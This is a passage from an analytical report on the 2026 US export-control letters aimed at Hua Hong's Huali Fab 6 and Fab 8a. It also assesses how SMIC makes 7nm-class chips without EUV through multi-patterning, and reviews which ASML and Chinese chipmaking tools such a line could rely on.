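The department needed letters because the existing rule depends on what the exporter knows. Since October 2022, the US has required a licence to ship chipmaking tools to a Chinese fab if the exporter knows that the fab makes FinFETs or logic chips at 16/14nm or below. Huali's website lists Fab 6 as a 28nm and 22nm plant, and a supplier could reasonably have believed that. Hua Hong and Huali were also not under trade sanctions, according to FDD, whereas SMIC and Huawei are both on the US trade blacklist. Once a supplier receives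 a letter naming Fab 6, it can no longer claim that it didn't know the restrictions applied there.

The department had used the same method in 2022, when it sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about their best AI processors, and to Lam, Applied and KLA about shipments to advanced Chinese fabs. Nvidia received its letter that August, and in October the department turned the restrictions into rules for the whole industry.

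### What US officials may have known

The letters went out about five weeks after Reuters reported on Huali's 7nm process. If officials were only reacting to the article, the letters provide no evidence beyond what Reuters' sources said.

The choice of sites suggests that officials had other information. Besides Fab 6, the letters named Fab 8a, which Freifeld's sources believed to be under construction. Fab 8a does not appear on the company's website, so officials can't have found it in Hua Hong's public list of fabs. In November 2025, before the 7nm story broke, the Pentagon reportedly considered adding Hua Hong to its list of Chinese military companies, according to FDD. That list is about military ties, though, so the episode doesn't show that anyone in Washington knew about a 7nm process at the time.

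Very little else is public about Fab 8a. Hua Hong's filings list fabs numbered up to 9 but skip 8, so the name fits the group's numbering. A new fab would help explain why shareholders put some 27.6 billion yuan into Huali in April 2025, most of which ended up on the unlisted side of the group. But no document connects that money to Fab 8a, and no source has described what the site will make. If it is for 7nm or better, Hua Hong is aiming for well over a few thousand wafers a month.

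The administration sent the letters even though President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and the letters could cost American companies a lot of money. This suggests that officials thought the risk was real, but it doesn't show that they had proof. According to the sources, officials believed only that the two sites "may" make advanced chips, and officials whose job is to slow China down would rather stop a harmless shipment than miss a harmful one.

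### What the toolmakers sold to Hua Hong

One of Freifeld's sources said that US suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one being refitted for more advanced chips. Fab 8a matches the first description and Fab 6 the second. Much of the loss could come from Fab 8a, because an empty building needs a complete set of machines, while Fab 6 already has a working production line. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much American equipment Huali was buying for 7nm.

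On the day of the report, Applied's shares fell 5.8%, KLA's 4.7% and Lam's 3.1%. All three companies depend heavily on China, as the following table shows. The figures for Applied and for Lam's earlier quarter come from TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026), and KLA's from *KLA Beat Across the Board*, in the newsletter handsoff. Lam Research published the figure for its June quarter.

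| Company | Main machines | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Deposition, etching, polishing, ion implantation | About 30% in a recent quarter |
| Lam Research | Etching, deposition, cleaning | About 35% in a recent quarter, 26% in the quarter to 28 June 2026 |
| KLA | Inspection and metrology | 24% in the quarter to March 2026 (about $820 million) |

Together, the three companies sell machines for most steps in the chipmaking cycle, but none makes lithography scanners. The letters therefore don't show how Huali prints its 7nm patterns.

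The US orders are evidence against a 7nm line that uses only Chinese equipment, because they would have had little purpose if Hua Hong had stopped buying American machines. But Fab 6 also makes 28nm and 22nm chips, so any American machines on order could have been for those processes, with a separate set of Chinese machines for 7nm in another part of the building.

This is possible but not very likely. Fabs normally run several processes through the same machines where they can, because each machine costs millions of dollars and earns nothing while idle. A complete second set would be expensive for an output of a few thousand wafers a month. More likely, 7nm production at Fab 6 shares at least some equipment with the older processes, and some of this shared equipment is American. It is not known which machines those are or how many there are.

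### What the companies disclosed afterwards

None of the toolmakers appears to have published a figure for its lost sales to Hua Hong. KLA came closest on its April call, when management described the effect on its forecasts as "fairly immaterial" and said the forecasts already included it. KLA had forecast revenue of $3.575 billion for the June quarter, plus or minus $200 million, and on the following call it reported a record $3.66 billion, 15% more than a year earlier.

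KLA's statement does not necessarily contradict the reported loss of billions, because the source was describing all American suppliers over an unspecified period. KLA was describing only the effect on itself in 2026, and it had not finished reading the letter.

Demand for KLA's machines also exceeded supply. On the April call, its managers described limits on supply and staffing and said customers were reserving delivery slots for 2027. In these conditions, KLA can sell a machine meant for Shanghai to another customer. Hua Hong could therefore have been a substantial customer even though losing it made little difference to KLA's revenue.

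Lam's figures look more like a loss. China's share of its revenue fell from 35% to 26%. If its Chinese sales had stayed the same, its sales elsewhere would have had to grow by about half. That is a lot for a few months, so Lam probably did sell less in China. But the letters were in force for only about nine of the quarter's thirteen weeks, and Chinese fabs tend to order in bursts, so the drop may have had nothing to do with Hua Hong.

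### Whether the letters will slow Huali down

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the letters "an overdue and welcome first step", but said they would have an effect only if they covered everything US toolmakers ship, including shipments from overseas subsidiaries. Lam has a large factory in Malaysia, and Applied and KLA both manufacture in Singapore, so a company might be able to fill the same order from Asia if the letters cover only exports from the United States. Reuters did not report whether they also cover shipments from other countries.

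Hua Hong may also be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones, according to Freifeld. FDD noted that ASML had serviced machines already installed in China and that Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, had sold key inputs to Chinese companies. FDD wanted Washington to consider using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

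Replacing a machine takes time even when an equivalent is for sale, because engineers have to adjust the process to the new machine and show that it doesn't lower the yield. Yield loss is a bigger worry at 7nm than at 28nm because the 7nm process has more steps.

The letters may still have come too late to stop the first stage of Huali's plan. To have capacity by the end of 2026, Huali would have needed to order most of the machines before April, and some had probably arrived. A halt to shipments would do more damage to a later expansion and to Fab 8a. The same is true of the supply of spare parts, if the "other materials" in the letters include them, though Fab 5's managers had already been stockpiling parts against this kind of risk.

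Overall, the letters look more likely to limit how far Huali can expand than to prevent it from making 7nm chips at all.

On 4 June, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and disrupting global supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a question about a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" for chips, and did not mention Hua Hong or the April letters. This was a standard diplomatic protest and is not evidence either way about whether Fab 6 is working on 7nm.

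### No rule yet, but a bill in Congress

The restrictions do not appear to have become a published rule by early December 2026, more than seven months after the letters. The 2022 Nvidia restrictions became one in about six weeks. A letter stays in force without a rule, so the delay doesn't mean that the department has dropped the matter. The Trump administration has used such letters fairly often and has not always followed them with regulations. But until there is a rule, the restrictions bind only the companies that received letters, and outsiders cannot read the terms.

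Congress may act first through the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that members of both parties introduced earlier in April, before the letters went out. According to TrendForce, the bill would name Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and China's leading memory makers as restricted companies and press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt the same controls as the United States. Allied controls would address the main weakness of the letters, which is that Hua Hong can turn to suppliers outside the United States.

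The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. The plan was public by July, when Beijing condemned it, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported. Two other bills, about AI chips rather than the machines that make them, were to be included too.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By that account, the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align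 their own controls. Negotiators had already softened the servicing rules. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the company would now need US permission to do so.

Within days the outcome looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said it might be left out of the defence bill and delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for some tighter controls. The Dutch government wants to stop the bill altogether, because it believes the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export, and China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The European Commission had also objected to one ally imposing controls on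 others.

Even if the bill passed quickly, Huali would have some time. If the president signed it at the end of December and the 150 days started then, allied governments would have until the end of May 2027 to change their controls. Until they did, Huali could keep buying whatever Dutch and Japanese rules allow. If the bill is not included in the defence package, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January.

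## What SMIC's chips show about making 7nm without EUV

SMIC has sold 7nm chips since at least 2022 without owning an EUV scanner, and outside laboratories have taken some of them apart. Nobody has a Huali 7nm chip to examine, so SMIC's are the best available guide to what Huali's line at Fab 6 would have to do. In June 2026 an American research firm wrote that SMIC is licensing its process to Huali, which could make SMIC's chips a very close guide.

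### What one exposure can print

The smallest half-pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure is about 36 nm, according to the resolution formula. A line and the gap next to it each take up one half-pitch, so lines can repeat no closer than about every 71 nm. Two of ASML's immersion models come close to this limit, with a resolution of 38 nm, or one line every 76 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

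SMIC's chips have much finer patterns. The most detailed public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). They cut thin slices through Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured them under an electron microscope. SMIC made this processor on N+3, its third 7nm-class process, after N+1 and N+2. For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner did the same with a MediaTek chip made on N6, a later version of TSMC's 7nm process.

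The table shows each feature's pitch, the distance between its repeats, in nanometres. The N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. They are less certain because SemiAnalysis had not taken apart the Kirin 9020, the last phone processor made on N+2.

| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | – | about 32 | 34 |
| Transistor gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
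| Metal 0 (lowest wires) | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Metal 1 | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Metal 2 | 42 | 40 | about 40 |
| Metal 3 | 44 | 44 | about 40 |
| Metal 4 to 6 | – | 80–82 | – |

On N+3, everything from the fins to metal 3 is too fine for a single immersion exposure. From metal 4 upwards, one exposure is enough, and chipmakers usually space the lines in those layers just widely enough to allow it. Only the transistors and the first few layers of wiring therefore need extra patterning steps, but these largely determine how many transistors fit on the chip.

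### Printing a layer twice

The simplest way around the limit is to split a layer between two exposures. Suppose a fab wants a line every 40 nm.

1. It covers the wafer with a hard mask, a tough film that will later serve as the stencil.
2. It prints every other line, 80 nm apart, and etches them into the hard mask.
3. It strips the resist, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines from a second mask, shifted by 40 nm.
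4. It etches these lines too, then transfers the combined pattern into the film below.

Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. The scanner can easily print each exposure, but shifting the second by exactly the right distance is difficult. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. Wires that are too close together interfere with each other or short-circuit.

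Overlay errors harm any chip because each layer has to connect to the one beneath it. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers that misplaced features touch over a smaller area, which raises the electrical resistance and makes the chip slower and use more power. When a fab splits a layer across multiple exposures, the same error also changes the spacing between features within that layer.

Two kinds of machine keep the overlay error small. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* explains that the scanner finds the existing pattern and aligns the new exposure to it. A separate metrology machine then measures the resulting overlay. If the error is too large, the fab can wash off the resist and print again, provided it hasn't yet etched the wafer.

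### Getting two or four lines from one

Self-aligned double patterning makes two lines out of each printed one, so the fab has no second set of lines to align.

1. The fab prints and etches temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine coats them with a thin, even film that covers the sides as well as the tops.
3. An etcher cuts straight down. It removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing against the sides of the mandrels. These leftovers are called spacers.
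4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there is now a line every 40 nm.
5. The fab prints and etches once more with a "cut" mask, to remove the pieces of line that the circuit doesn't need.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC makes the N+3 fins this way. SMIC prints mandrels every 128 nm, then the first spacers form lines every 64 nm and the second form lines every 32 nm.

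With a scanner that prints lines every 76 nm, double patterning can place lines as close as about 38 nm apart, which is the spacing of metal 1 on N+3. Metal 0's wires are 32.5 nm apart, too close for double patterning, and their widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. On N+2, all the wires are at least 40 nm apart, so double patterning is enough for every wiring layer. That makes N+2 considerably easier for another fab to take over.

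Self-alignment mostly moves errors to other machines rather than removing them. The spacing now depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film. If the mandrels are 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. If the film is 1 nm too thick, every second gap is 2 nm too narrow.

The cut mask also makes overlay a concern again. With lines every 32 nm, a cut centred on one line can shift about 8 nm either way before it leaves a sliver of that line or nicks the neighbouring one. Errors in the size of the cut and the position of the lines reduce that margin.

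### Why the other machines matter so much

A fab without EUV needs a sequence of steps to do what an EUV scanner does in one exposure, and most of those steps take place outside the lithography scanner. A quadruple-patterned layer needs two spacer films, two spacer etches and two rounds of mandrel removal, plus the cuts. The fab also has to measure the mandrels and films between steps, because a 1 nm error in either shows up in the finished pattern. A fault in one mandrel can spread to all the lines formed from it.

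The extra steps also lower yield. If multi-patterning adds 200 steps and each ruins 0.01% of the dies, the fab loses an extra 2%. If each ruins 0.1%, it loses an extra 18%.

Ahmad and Wagner found that in the Kirin 9030, the trenches for the metal 0 wires narrow towards the bottom more than those for metal 1 and 2. A slight taper is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes, but they attribute the size of this taper to the trenches' tight spacing and depth. This is an etching and filling problem that a better scanner would not directly solve.

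A fab without EUV depends most heavily on the kinds of machine that American toolmakers sell, so the US orders of April 2026 could hurt a 7nm line without affecting its scanners. For the same reason, Chinese suppliers could make a real contribution to Huali's process without a scanner of their own.

### Three generations of SMIC chips

The first evidence came in 2022, when the Canadian teardown company TechInsights examined the processor of a bitcoin mining machine called MinerVa. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* described it as the most advanced SMIC product the company had seen. Mining chips are a relatively easy first product for a new process because they repeat one small circuit many times and need little memory. According to eeNews Europe's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, TechInsights thought that SMIC had probably shrunk the logic but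 not the memory cells, and that the chip might be a stepping stone to a true 7nm process.

Whether this process, N+1, deserved the 7nm label was debatable. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, noted that its fins, gates and wires were loosely spaced. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that the gates and metal 2 wires were as far apart as on TSMC's older 10nm process. But SMIC had made the standard cells, the building blocks of a logic circuit, shorter. Engineers measure cell height in tracks, the number of metal 2 wires that fit across the cell. SMIC's cells had 6 tracks and TSMC's 10nm cells had 8.25, so SMIC's were 27% shorter at the same wire spacing. The shorter cells brought the density to 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Jones accepted the label.

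SMIC reached 7nm density partly through clever layout rather than finer printing. This matters for Huali because one company can give another its layout rules, but not a restricted scanner.

It is less clear how much SMIC's process drew on TSMC's. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities between the two companies' 7nm processes, and heise online repeated earlier reports that SMIC had copied TSMC's. Jones thought SMIC might have adopted some elements but saw too many differences for it to be a straight copy. Measurements can't establish how the similarities arose.

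The second chip was harder to dismiss than the miner because it was a complete phone processor. In September 2023 TechInsights found the Kirin 9000S in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and identified the process as N+2. It measured the spacing of the gates, fins and lower wires, and concluded that the chip was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than 5nm. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* called N+2 the most advanced non-EUV process with everything such a chip needs, including dense memory, that the firm had found at a Chinese foundry. Huawei went on to use N+2 for two more generations of phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

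The die measured 107 square millimetres, only 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process. Huawei had put less on the chip, however, so the similar size makes SMIC look closer to TSMC than it was. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei dropped one of the larger AI cores, probably to save space.

The third chip, the Kirin 9030, appeared in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as N+3 and found it significantly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly ahead of TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million. The size of N+2's cells implies a density of roughly 93 million, so N+2 was only a little denser than N+1, and most of the increase in density came with N+3.

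The laboratories disagree on some details, including how much the gate spacing shrank from N+2 to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner put the reduction at 9.5%, but TechInsights saw little improvement, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

SMIC's progress has been steady but slower than it could have been. In 2022 Jones thought that SMIC might match the spacings of TSMC's first 7nm process in 2023. By Ahmad and Wagner's figures, its gates matched TSMC's spacing only with N+3, about two years later. Shrinking the cells much further looks harder still, because SMIC would have to bring the metal 2 wires to about 35 nm apart, and that layer would then need quadruple patterning as well.

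### What a teardown leaves out

A teardown does not directly measure yield, because the laboratory examines only working chips sold in shops, not the dies that SMIC threw away.

Cost is only slightly easier to work out from a chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the sequence of steps and the full set of masks, from which an analyst can estimate the cost of a wafer. But the estimate also depends on how fast the machines run and how often the fab has to redo a step, and neither can be determined by examining the chip.

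A teardown also doesn't show which machines made a chip. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double patterning from quadruple in their cross-sections, but not what wavelength of light the scanner used. The chips are consistent with SMIC working without EUV, but we know that it does because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The phrase "without access to western equipment" in the title of TechInsights' comparison goes well beyond what a teardown can establish. It is also wrong if taken literally, since SMIC prints its chips on Dutch scanners.

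Conclusions about other products also need care. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 is not viable for AI processors, because they are much larger than phone chips and yields would be low. This was a forecast based on the technology's limits and the newness of the process. Huawei was presumably more hopeful, since it used N+3 for its main AI processor that year.

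### Which scanners ASML can sell to China

ASML's immersion scanners have model names beginning with NXT, and models with higher numbers are generally newer and more accurate. The rules on selling them to China have tightened in stages.

| Model | Terms for sales to China |
|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence required since 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | US restrictions for some advanced fabs since late 2023; Dutch licence required since September 2024 |

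The US restrictions come from *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said they covered certain mid-range immersion machines and a limited number of advanced fabs. It also disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of the better models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. In September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of the two older models from the Americans (ASML, 2024).

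Under these terms, officials can approve a scanner for a 28nm fab but refuse the same model for a 7nm fab. Fab 6 was publicly known as a 28nm and 22nm plant, so it may have remained eligible for scanners longer than SMIC's advanced fabs did.

heise online's figure of 1.5 nm for the best overlay that ASML may sell to China falls between the NXT:1980i and the NXT:2000i. It refers to a test called dedicated chuck overlay, in which the wafer returns to the same table in the same machine for the second exposure. Errors are usually larger when a fab sends wafers through whichever scanner is free. If the two exposures of a split layer are 1.5 nm out and the gaps are 20 nm wide, the error takes up 7.5% of the gap, and a machine that achieves 1 nm reduces that to 5%. That doesn't rule out 7nm. Tom's Hardware considers even the NXT:1970i and 1980i suitable for 7nm-class chips with multi-patterning.

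SMIC probably has the better ASML immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware reported in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that SMIC "allegedly" uses the NXT:2000i, and that some of the restricted models were already installed at companies like SMIC. Chinese companies could buy these machines without a Dutch licence before the 2023 rules. SMIC was also testing a Chinese-made immersion scanner, but heise online's *7 nanometers* expected SMIC to keep relying on ASML for now.

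China took 41% of ASML's machines in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Most of these scanners are presumably for older processes, but nobody outside the industry can trace each one to its fab. Their model numbers may also be misleading, because Chinese owners are reportedly upgrading older machines through the grey market.

The MATCH Act would extend the restrictions to more immersion models. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, though the argument is plausible. For a 7nm line, the bill's servicing rules could matter more than its sales rules, because a scanner that drifts out of adjustment loses the overlay accuracy that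 multi-patterning requires.

### SMIC and Huali compared

| | SMIC | Huali |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | ASML immersion, allegedly including the NXT:2000i | Models unknown; very likely ASML immersion machines bought for 28nm |
| FinFET experience | Volume production at 14nm since 2019 | None publicly known |
| 7nm-class work | Chips on sale since at least 2022 | Research since 2025, according to one Reuters source |
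| Customers | Huawei and others | Biren, according to one source; Huawei reportedly planning to follow |
| Finished 7nm-class chips | A bitcoin miner, four generations of phone processors and AI processors | None found |

SMIC is ahead of Huali on every point where information is available. The gap in experience is probably the most serious, because multi-patterning depends on adjusting many machines to each other, and engineers learn to do that largely by running wafers. According to TechInsights, SMIC took two years to get from 14nm to 7nm, and the result was a mining chip. Dense memory came about a year later. Huali is apparently trying to go straight from 22nm to AI processors, which are large and need a lot of memory.

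heise online's suggestion that Huali was adopting SMIC's process was only an inference. In June, however, Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to "HLMC/Hua Hong" (HLMC is Huali's English abbreviation), at the government's direction rather than by choice. They gave no source, and the statement is a single sentence in a long article about something else, so it is not proof. But it fits both the government pressure that Nikkei Asia reported and Huali's short timetable, so Huali probably is working from SMIC's process.

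N+2 seems the more likely starting point. Reuters' sources spoke of plain 7nm, and N+2's wires don't need quadruple patterning. N+3 would suit Huawei's current AI processor better, but SMIC itself began shipping N+3 chips only in late 2025.

A licence would give Huali the layout rules and the sequence of steps, but not the same machines as SMIC. If Fab 6 has older scanners than SMIC, or has to replace American etchers with Chinese ones, its engineers will have to readjust many of the steps, and a recipe that works at SMIC could at first produce far fewer good chips in Fab 6.

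If Huali adopted N+2 unchanged, a teardown of its first 7nm chip should show gates about 63 nm apart, lowest wires about 40 nm apart and cells about 252 nm tall.

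## What trials of Chinese tools show

Chinese companies sell every type of machine that a 7nm line needs, but few of those machines have a public record of working at 7nm. Etchers have the best record and lithography scanners the worst. Reuters' source said Chinese suppliers had supported Huali's research but did not describe their machines, so the track record of each type is the best available guide to what Fab 6 could be using.

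### Machine by machine

The table lists the most advanced logic process in which each type of Chinese machine is documented to have been used. Most entries are based on the suppliers' own statements and stock-market filings, mostly from 2021 to 2023, so the machines may now be used in more advanced processes. Suppliers also have good reason not to advertise 7nm customers, because the publicity could bring US sanctions on both the supplier and the customer.

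| Machine | Leading Chinese suppliers | Most advanced documented use | Foreign suppliers they would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner | Yuliangsheng, Aishengna, SMEE | 28nm-class machine on trial at SMIC | ASML |
| Track | Kingsemi, SiCarrier | 28nm | Tokyo Electron |
| Etcher | AMEC, Naura | 5nm, at foreign customers | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Piotech, Naura | 14nm, with trials at 10nm and below | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ASM |
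| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | 28nm | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | 28nm, with trials at 14nm | Applied Materials, Ebara |
| Ion implanter | Kingstone, CETC | 28nm | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Inspection and metrology | Skyverse, SiCarrier | 28nm | KLA |

AMEC says in its annual reports that leading foreign customers use its etchers on 7nm and 5nm lines. That is good evidence that a Chinese machine can meet the standard, but a 7nm process has many different etching steps, and an etcher that suits one may not suit another.

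ACM Research has the best-documented connection to Huali. Its filings with US regulators have listed the Hua Hong group, including Huali, among its largest customers. Fab 6 therefore probably already has Chinese cleaning machines bought for 28nm, and some of them could also clean 7nm wafers.

National purchasing figures show the same relative strengths. Chinese-made tools accounted for 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, according to figures from the country's semiconductor industry association reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The share was above 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for older processes or packaging.

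TechInsights gave a much lower figure for the domestic share of purchases, 11.3% in 2024, as Pan, Zhu and colleagues reported for Reuters in May 2025. The two organisations probably count different things, since otherwise Chinese toolmakers would have tripled their share within a year. Both figures also cover all processes, old and new. For 7nm and below, the Chinese outlet Jiemian put the domestic share at almost zero, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC used American equipment to make the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro.

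The memory maker YMTC is the best reason to think this could change quickly. American suppliers provided about half of its equipment before the US restricted its purchases in 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But YMTC makes flash memory, which gains capacity mainly by stacking more layers. Stacking depends on deposition and etching, where Chinese suppliers are strongest, and much less on fine lithography and overlay.

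Huali will be under pressure to follow. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear how strictly officials apply this to advanced lines. In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that Chinese toolmakers had record orders stretching into 2027, but that component shortages could delay deliveries.

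### SiCarrier

SiCarrier is the only toolmaker that Reuters' source named in connection with Huali's 7nm work. The Shenzhen city government owns the company, which was founded in 2021. The city's investment vehicle has also put money into Peng Xin Wei and SwaySure, two chipmakers linked to Huawei, according to TechNode (2025).

Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but their staff have close ties. Industry executives told Pan and colleagues that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools, and one source said Huawei had lent SiCarrier several people from its chip-design arm, HiSilicon. Li Zhoujian, who runs SiCarrier's metrology and inspection business, is a Huawei veteran and sits on a body that represents Huawei's employee shareholders, according to Chen (2025) in *China's new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions*. TrendForce (2025)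 reported that SiCarrier's technology chief, Dai Jun, is on SMIC's board. The US put SiCarrier on its trade blacklist in December 2024.

SiCarrier was little known until March 2025, when it showed about 30 machines at the Semicon China trade fair in Shanghai. They covered deposition, etching, heat treatment, inspection, measurement and electrical testing. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025) also describes a track for 14nm and below, and an atomic layer deposition machine for films at sub-5nm precision. SiCarrier did not show any scanners. Selling such a wide range of tools would put it in competition with Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron.

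Accounts differ on whether the machines were ready. Du Lijun, who heads the process-equipment business, said at the fair that the tools for heat treatment, etching and thin films could already support mass production and were ready for advanced logic chips. But two sources told Pan and colleagues that most of the range was still in development. Analysts at the broker Bernstein thought it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have designed machines this complex and finished testing them with customers.

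The measuring machines were probably further along than the rest. TechInsights' *Inside SiCarrier’s Ambitious WFE Roadmap* (2025) found that some of SiCarrier's metrology and inspection tools had already achieved commercial success with leading Chinese fabs. Two of Reuters' sources thought SiCarrier had the most potential in this field because no Chinese company dominated it.

TrendForce, citing Jiemian's sources, reported that by September 2025 SiCarrier had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) and that its customers included SMIC and Hua Hong. This supports the Reuters report of six months later, because a different newsroom had already connected SiCarrier with Hua Hong. But Hua Hong has seven fabs, and Jiemian's sources did not connect the orders with Fab 6 or 7nm. SiCarrier expected revenue of only 4.5 billion yuan in 2025, so it had probably not delivered most of the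 machines on order.

Some foundries have avoided SiCarrier because they fear it would pass their trade secrets to Huawei. A toolmaker has to see a customer's process settings to adjust its machines, and one of Reuters' sources called this a bigger problem than the machines themselves. Huali has less reason to worry, since Huawei is reportedly already helping it with 7nm and planning to become a customer. That makes Fab 6 one of the more natural places for SiCarrier to test its tools.

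Very little is public about the Shenzhen tests, and Reuters' source gave neither their site nor their results. TrendForce, citing a Financial Times analysis of satellite images, reports that SiCarrier and SwaySure have plants near Huawei's own site in the city. SiCarrier therefore had several possible places to run wafers. It has also reportedly set up a test facility in Shanghai. A successful test in Shenzhen would show that a machine can process wafers, but Fab 6 would still have to qualify the machine within its own sequence of steps.

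### The scanner at SMIC

SiCarrier works on lithography through Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022 in which it holds shares. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. The scanner is a 28nm-class machine, meaning it can print the layers of a 28nm chip in single exposures. SMIC hoped to use it with multi-patterning to make 7nm chips, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). Yuliangsheng made most of the parts in China but still imported some.

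Early results were reportedly promising, but SMIC did not expect to use the machine on its production lines before 2027. In *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, van Gerven (2025) argues that even a successful trial would leave years of work before high-yield production.

The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in about 2008. Tom's Hardware considers the later NXT:1970i and 1980i the oldest ASML models suitable for 7nm. ASML specified the NXT:1950i's overlay at about 2.5 nm. Yuliangsheng has not published a figure for its scanner, which could be better or worse. An overlay error of 2.5 nm would take up 12.5% of a 20 nm gap between wires, compared with 7.5% for an error of 1.5 nm.

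China's older scanner maker, the state-backed SMEE, is further behind. Its most advanced product on sale is a 90nm-class machine without immersion. SMEE showed an immersion scanner for 28nm, the SSA800, at Semicon China in March 2026, according to *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* (배, 2026), a Korean account of the industry. As of August, no fab had put one into use, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for an older type of scanner with an overlay of 15 nm. That machine is for much coarser patterns, so its overlay is a poor guide to the SSA800's, but it does indicate what SMEE could reliably deliver at the time.

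### Aishengna's first machines

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in an article The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

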